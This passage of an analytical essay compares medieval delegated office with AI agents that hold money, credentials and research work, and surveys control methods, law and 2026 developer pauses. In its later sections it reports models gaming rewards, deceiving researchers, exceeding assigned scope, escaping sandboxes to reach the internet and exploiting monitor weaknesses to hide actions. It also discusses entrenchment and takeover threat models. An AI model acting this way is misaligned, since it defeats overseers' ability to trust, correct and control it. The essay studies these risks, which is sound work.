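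Others support similar rights for different reasons. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AI workers would improve the economy. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and aiming, in the long term, to give them many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves. That would end delegation, because the agent would no longer hold its position on anyone's behalf.

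### Ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that people and AI systems are heading for a contest. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what it is in a position to do. An agent that is very good at purchasing can still spend only what the hospital's bank lets it spend. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", according to a passage quoted in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They think staying in control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

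Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods that engineers and auditors already use. An operator can give each agent only the permissions its task requires, a rule called least privilege. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when something looks wrong, and fail-safes limit the damage if it breaks down. People can also audit a system's records, monitor it as it runs and, for some programs, prove mathematically that it will stay within set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did, which would give institutions time to adopt these methods.

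The English sheriffs and the baillis of Philip II support their case. The English kings and Philip II put a second officer in the district, paid him separately or moved him to another post, and made him report. They didn't need nobler or more loyal men than Charlemagne's counts. A hospital can do something similar by keeping its payments system out of the purchasing agent's control.

But Charlemagne had institutions too. His laws provided for inspections, reports and removal from office, yet counts still took royal land for themselves. Kings could afford stricter control only later, when they had the coin to pay salaries. Modern firms can afford such checks from the start, but may drop them to cut costs, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. The disagreement is largely about whether operators will keep paying for precautions when nothing has gone wrong for years and their competitors have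 stopped.

Salib and Goldstein think giving rights to moderately powerful AI systems reduces danger because conflict with those systems is otherwise practically certain. If ordinary checks can control the systems, giving them property adds a risk of entrenchment without preventing any conflict.

### Where the comparison is weak

The best reason to doubt that AI agents will follow the path of the counts is that a developer can retrain an agent or switch it off. Charlemagne could frighten the fictional Count Rotger with the loss of his county, but he couldn't change what Rotger wanted. However, retraining helps only if the developer notices the problem and the new version turns out as intended, and Salib and Goldstein hold that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Switching off an agent also leaves its work undone, so a hospital with no human buyers might put up with a bad agent for years.

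Rulers can lose control of delegated power even when its holders can't pass it to their children, so it may not be enough that an agent has no family either. Counts wanted their offices for their sons, and a county's history often depended on marriages and childless deaths. But the German bishops had no lawful heirs, and kings still lost control of their lands. Barring the Mamluks' sons from their fathers' rank did not stop the Mamluks themselves from taking power, as *al-Mamluk Takeover* recounts.

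An AI agent's lack of heirs is also less of a safeguard because the agent doesn't die. A count's death let the king choose again without insulting anyone, and Charles the Bald used such an opportunity in 867 to pass over Robert the Strong's young sons. With an AI agent, the operator has to create the vacancy. A fixed term would do this, much as short terms of office did for the rulers Weber described.

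An AI agent is harder to identify than a count. There was only one Rotger, but a company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, change them next month and delete half of them. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, it isn't obvious which of them owes the money. *How to Count AIs* proposes to solve this with A-corps, companies through which AI agents would hold resources. Whatever entities controlled an A-corp would depend on its funds, so a court could influence them by threatening those funds, without having to tell the copies apart. An A-corp would also be durable, so a new version of an agent could take it over, much as a monastery's estates kept a family's influence together in Alsace.

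The firm that runs the agent may be the one that becomes entrenched. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses whether advanced AI, pictured as a country of geniuses in a data centre, would be ruled by the company that owns the data centre or by the AI itself. It describes concentrated power in either as a possible "default path". *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

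A firm meets the six conditions much more easily than its software does. It already owns property and can outlive its managers, its customers may be unable to leave, and governments may compete to host it. The law and most of the public accept that it is entitled to what it has. In that case the firm resembles Rotger, with the agent in the role of the officials who kept his county running.

AI might also entrench the ruler who delegates authority. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people can now delegate tasks only to other humans, whose goals often differ from their own. Much of Carolingian history follows from that difference. A king whose counts never cheated him and never changed their minds would have had little reason to fear revolt, however badly he governed. Charles the Simple lost his throne in 922 because his magnates could withdraw their support, and a ruler with AI officials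 might never face that threat.

### Where it may be stronger

The comparison may understate the danger, partly because agents can act so quickly. More than two centuries separate Charlemagne's complaints at Nijmegen from Odo of Blois's letter to Robert II, and a king who spotted the trend had decades to resist it. Agents can make thousands of deals in a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that feedback between wealth and ability already exists in human society, but that the systems where agents operate may lack controls on less familiar resources, such as reputation.

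AI could also preserve an arrangement far more exactly than any family could. The noble houses Bouchard describes failed through childless deaths and quarrels between brothers. Forethought argues that computers could store many copies of a detailed set of values, with error correction, making accidental change extremely unlikely even over millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a government could store and copy its whole regime and make binding commitments that last indefinitely.

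Kings relied on rivalry among their nobles to control them. Edward the Confessor could exile Earl Godwine in 1051 because the other earls brought their men to the king, and Frederick Barbarossa brought down Henry the Lion with the help of princes who wanted his lands. If copies of one AI model held most of the posts, an operator might find no independent agent to use against them. Copying also helps the operator, because a fault an inspector finds in one copy is probably present in the rest, and the developer can correct them all together.

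Salib and Goldstein warn that if an AI agent could easily act together with many copies of itself, rights to trade and own property might no longer give it enough reason to keep the peace. They give this as a reason to deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Frankish magnates sometimes protected one another's claims, as when nearly all the counts of Francia abandoned Charles the Simple over Hagano in 920, but they also fought over land and offices. A hospital that wanted to replace its purchasing agent might discover that its bank, insurer and main suppliers all used copies of the same model. If those copies sided with the agent, the hospital would have a harder task than Charles, who could still bargain with his counts one at a time.

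## What AI agents hold today and how easily it is withdrawn

The hospital and its purchasing agent are imaginary, but companies now give AI agents money, passwords and some real work. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), took some of this back when their agents overstepped. The record is short and comes mostly from the companies themselves.

### Whose money agents spend

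On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called "dots", buy things online. According to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), a user saves a payment card and asks a dot to find a product. Before each purchase, the user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves the sale with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network supplies a substitute number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. OpenAI first offered the service to a limited group of subscribers in the United States.

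An agent using ChatGPT Wallet owns nothing. It buys with the user's card and must ask permission for each purchase. A benefice gave its holder much more freedom. But OpenAI plans to loosen the arrangement and expects users eventually to let agents buy on their own within limits on spending, product type or time period, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026). An agent with a monthly allowance would hold something closer to a benefice.

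Some digital currency companies already work this way. In February 2026 the exchange Coinbase launched wallets with which agents can spend, earn and trade. Users can cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*). The wallets use a payment protocol called x402. An agent asks a server for something, such as a data set, the server replies with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request with proof of payment (Philips, 2026, *Why agentic commerce needs wallets built for policy and auditability*). Coinbase counted more than 50 million x402 transactions by February. In May, Circle introduced tools that let agents hold and spend USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar, within set limits.

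AI agents can already control money through cards and digital wallets, but these products give no sign that agents own it, despite the word "wallet". The cardholder owes any debt on the card, and the user sets the limits on the digital wallet. An agent's earnings would resemble an allod only if the agent could keep them after the owner cancelled its authority, and neither Coinbase nor Circle advertises that.

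The sums are also small. Juniper Research, a market research firm, estimates that agents will handle about $8 billion of purchases in 2026, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*. Juniper expects $1.5 trillion by 2030, but that would be nearly 190 times as much in four years, so the forecast deserves little weight.

Shops can refuse to deal with agents, too. Shortly after Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site. Bakolia's *ChatGPT Wallet Lets OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Shop On Your Behalf* reports that Amazon's rules for 2026 also require agents to identify themselves and to stop using its services on request. Either the user or the shop can therefore end an agent's authority to buy there.

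### Permissions that outlast the task

An owner who cancels an AI agent's spending limit still has to find every other key the agent holds. Philips, an engineer at an American bank, says teams often give an agent a company card or an API key, a password that lets one program use another. Copies then turn up in scripts and in systems not designed to hold them, so a key issued for one job can still work long after the job is done. He recommends a wallet that keeps the keys away from the agent, issues short-lived approvals, and lets the accountable owner pause or revoke the agent's authority in one place.

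The leading developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain customer data or its models. Standing access is permission that stays on even when no one is using it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar effort to reduce standing privileges in its research systems. Neither company published a count of the accounts involved, so the extent of the problem is unknown.

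Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes a rule for a related danger, in which an agent uses a permission it received for one purpose to do something else. Many computer systems check only whether a program possesses the right credential. Gallo's rule would also make them check which request led to the action. Each request starts with the permissions that its sender chooses to pass on. Every later step must prove that it follows from the step before, and it may not hold a permission that the previous step lacked. If Cᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, the rule is

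Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

which means that the set can stay the same or shrink but never grow. A permission that drops out at one step cannot come back at a later one.

Suppose that in January a hospital's finance director gives the purchasing agent a credential to pay one supplier's overdue bills. In March, a ward clerk who may place orders but not make payments asks the agent to order gloves from the same supplier. The supplier replies to the order by demanding immediate payment, and the agent, which still has the January credential, tries to use it to pay. A system that checks only whether the agent holds a credential allows the payment. Under Gallo's rule, the system refuses it, because the chain begins with the clerk's request, which carried permission only to order gloves, and no later step can add permission to pay. The credential still works for actions that follow from the finance director's own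 request.

At Nijmegen Charlemagne had complained of much the same misuse, by counts who put royal serfs to work on their own land.

Gallo's rule does not make old permissions expire. If the finance director told the agent to keep the storeroom stocked and pay for whatever it needed, that task might never end, and the agent could keep its permission to pay for years without breaking the rule. A hospital would still need to set fixed terms for permissions. Gallo also assumes that nobody can forge the proof that links one step to the next, and leaves building that proof to separate work.

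### What the law allows an agent to hold

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from its AI has been unable to argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). It does not directly govern what an agent may own, but it gives operators a strong reason to keep the power to stop their agents.

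Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives. Human owners or developers would be responsible for any harm the systems caused. The bill would also make marriage to an AI legally impossible, because Claggett wanted to stop AI from gaining a spouse's power to make financial and medical decisions. Realnoe Vremya's *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью*, a Russian news report, says that earlier initiatives in Utah and Missouri influenced him. At that point the Ohio bill was still a proposal awaiting its first hearing.

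A strict reading of "managing bank accounts" might forbid ordinary delegation as well as ownership, because an agent that pays bills from a customer's account within a monthly limit is arguably managing it.

A company such as an A-corp would be the obvious way around such a ban. Suppose a man sets up a company, puts money in it and lets an agent make all the decisions. As Fox News describes it, Ohio's bill would stop the agent from serving as an executive but would not stop a human director from approving whatever the agent suggested. The company would own the money and the director would be legally in charge, even if he never turned down a suggestion.

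These measures count against entrenchment, since none of them gives an agent a property claim it could defend in court. But a legal ban on ownership works only to the extent that it is enforced, as Hildebert's family showed near Limoges.

Claggett's bill also touches on how people feel about AI. In a survey by the marketing firm Fractl, cited by Fox News, 22 per cent of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, 3 per cent considered one a romantic partner, and 16 per cent had wondered whether the chatbot they were talking to was sentient. Some users are therefore attached to chatbots, but the survey does not show whether they would fight to keep a system that its maker wanted to withdraw. People can also be fond of a chatbot without believing that it has a right to its position.

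### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

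Anthropic made these estimates from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. It acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). If the models tended to give Claude too much credit, the 26 per cent figure would be too high. The same bias in both months would affect the size of the rise less, and the rise is so large that rating errors alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic's staff may also have left clearer records of work they did with Claude than of work they did alone.

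Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Even if accurate, that figure does not measure dependence, because people can hand over a task and still be able to do it. Anthropic's dependence would be mild if its engineers could take the work back and finish it in twice the time, and severe if they no longer understood their own software. The share is high enough to make the second possibility worth testing.

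OpenAI's account is similar. In September it claimed to have an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day. But *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Both firms clearly use agents heavily, but nobody has measured how much their work would suffer without them.

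Automated systems do most of the inspection. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these went to people. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that it reviewed 50 to 100 million a week and sent people about one in every one to two million.

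This could still be better inspection than the missi provided, since most transcripts presumably record routine work and the monitors examine every action. The danger is that a fault in the monitors goes unnoticed. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

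Human checks can also fail. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic has since tightened its rules for dismissing warnings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its own staff's.

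Inspection was thus falling behind at Anthropic in the spring, and the company responded by spending more on it. OpenAI also spent more, and estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it inspects.

### What the developers took back in 2026

Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic has reported that its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Researchers also stage scenarios to see whether a model will resist replacement, but these are a poor guide to how hard it would be to replace an agent working in a real company. The pauses that followed the incidents are better evidence.

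Most of them concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The table relies on the two companies' posts, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* for the September pause, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) for the cancelled model. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* gives the date the company restarted its largest run.

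| 2026 | Company | What it stopped or withdrew | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on its model Mythos Preview | For good |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
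| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though a successor came out nearly two months later |

In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from before these habits appeared, changed the training environments and trained it again, losing three days of work. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it detected a similar tendency to cheat only late in training.

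The April freeze was more disruptive. Anthropic found faults in over 10 per cent of the environments it was using and returned them to use only after repairing them. In a separate security drive that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

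OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company's August post gives a monetary figure for this.

The September pause came closest to a ruler suspending his own officials, because OpenAI stopped its staff from using its most capable models as well as stopping training. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. It thus needed agents to find out whether it could safely resume using them. Human testers might have found the same flaws, but probably not within 11 days.

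Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a harder commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, which had released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with the new version in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI cancelled the model, whose main attraction was its independence, saying that it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

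Competition did not prevent this, although it may have limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It claimed that the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

These cases are good evidence that a developer can still stop its own agents, at least for a few weeks. But both companies were unusually well placed to do so, because they owned the models, controlled the training systems, and had engineers who could repair what went wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra had also never been released, so no customer had reorganised its work around it. A hospital that wanted to remove its purchasing agent after five years would have none of these advantages.
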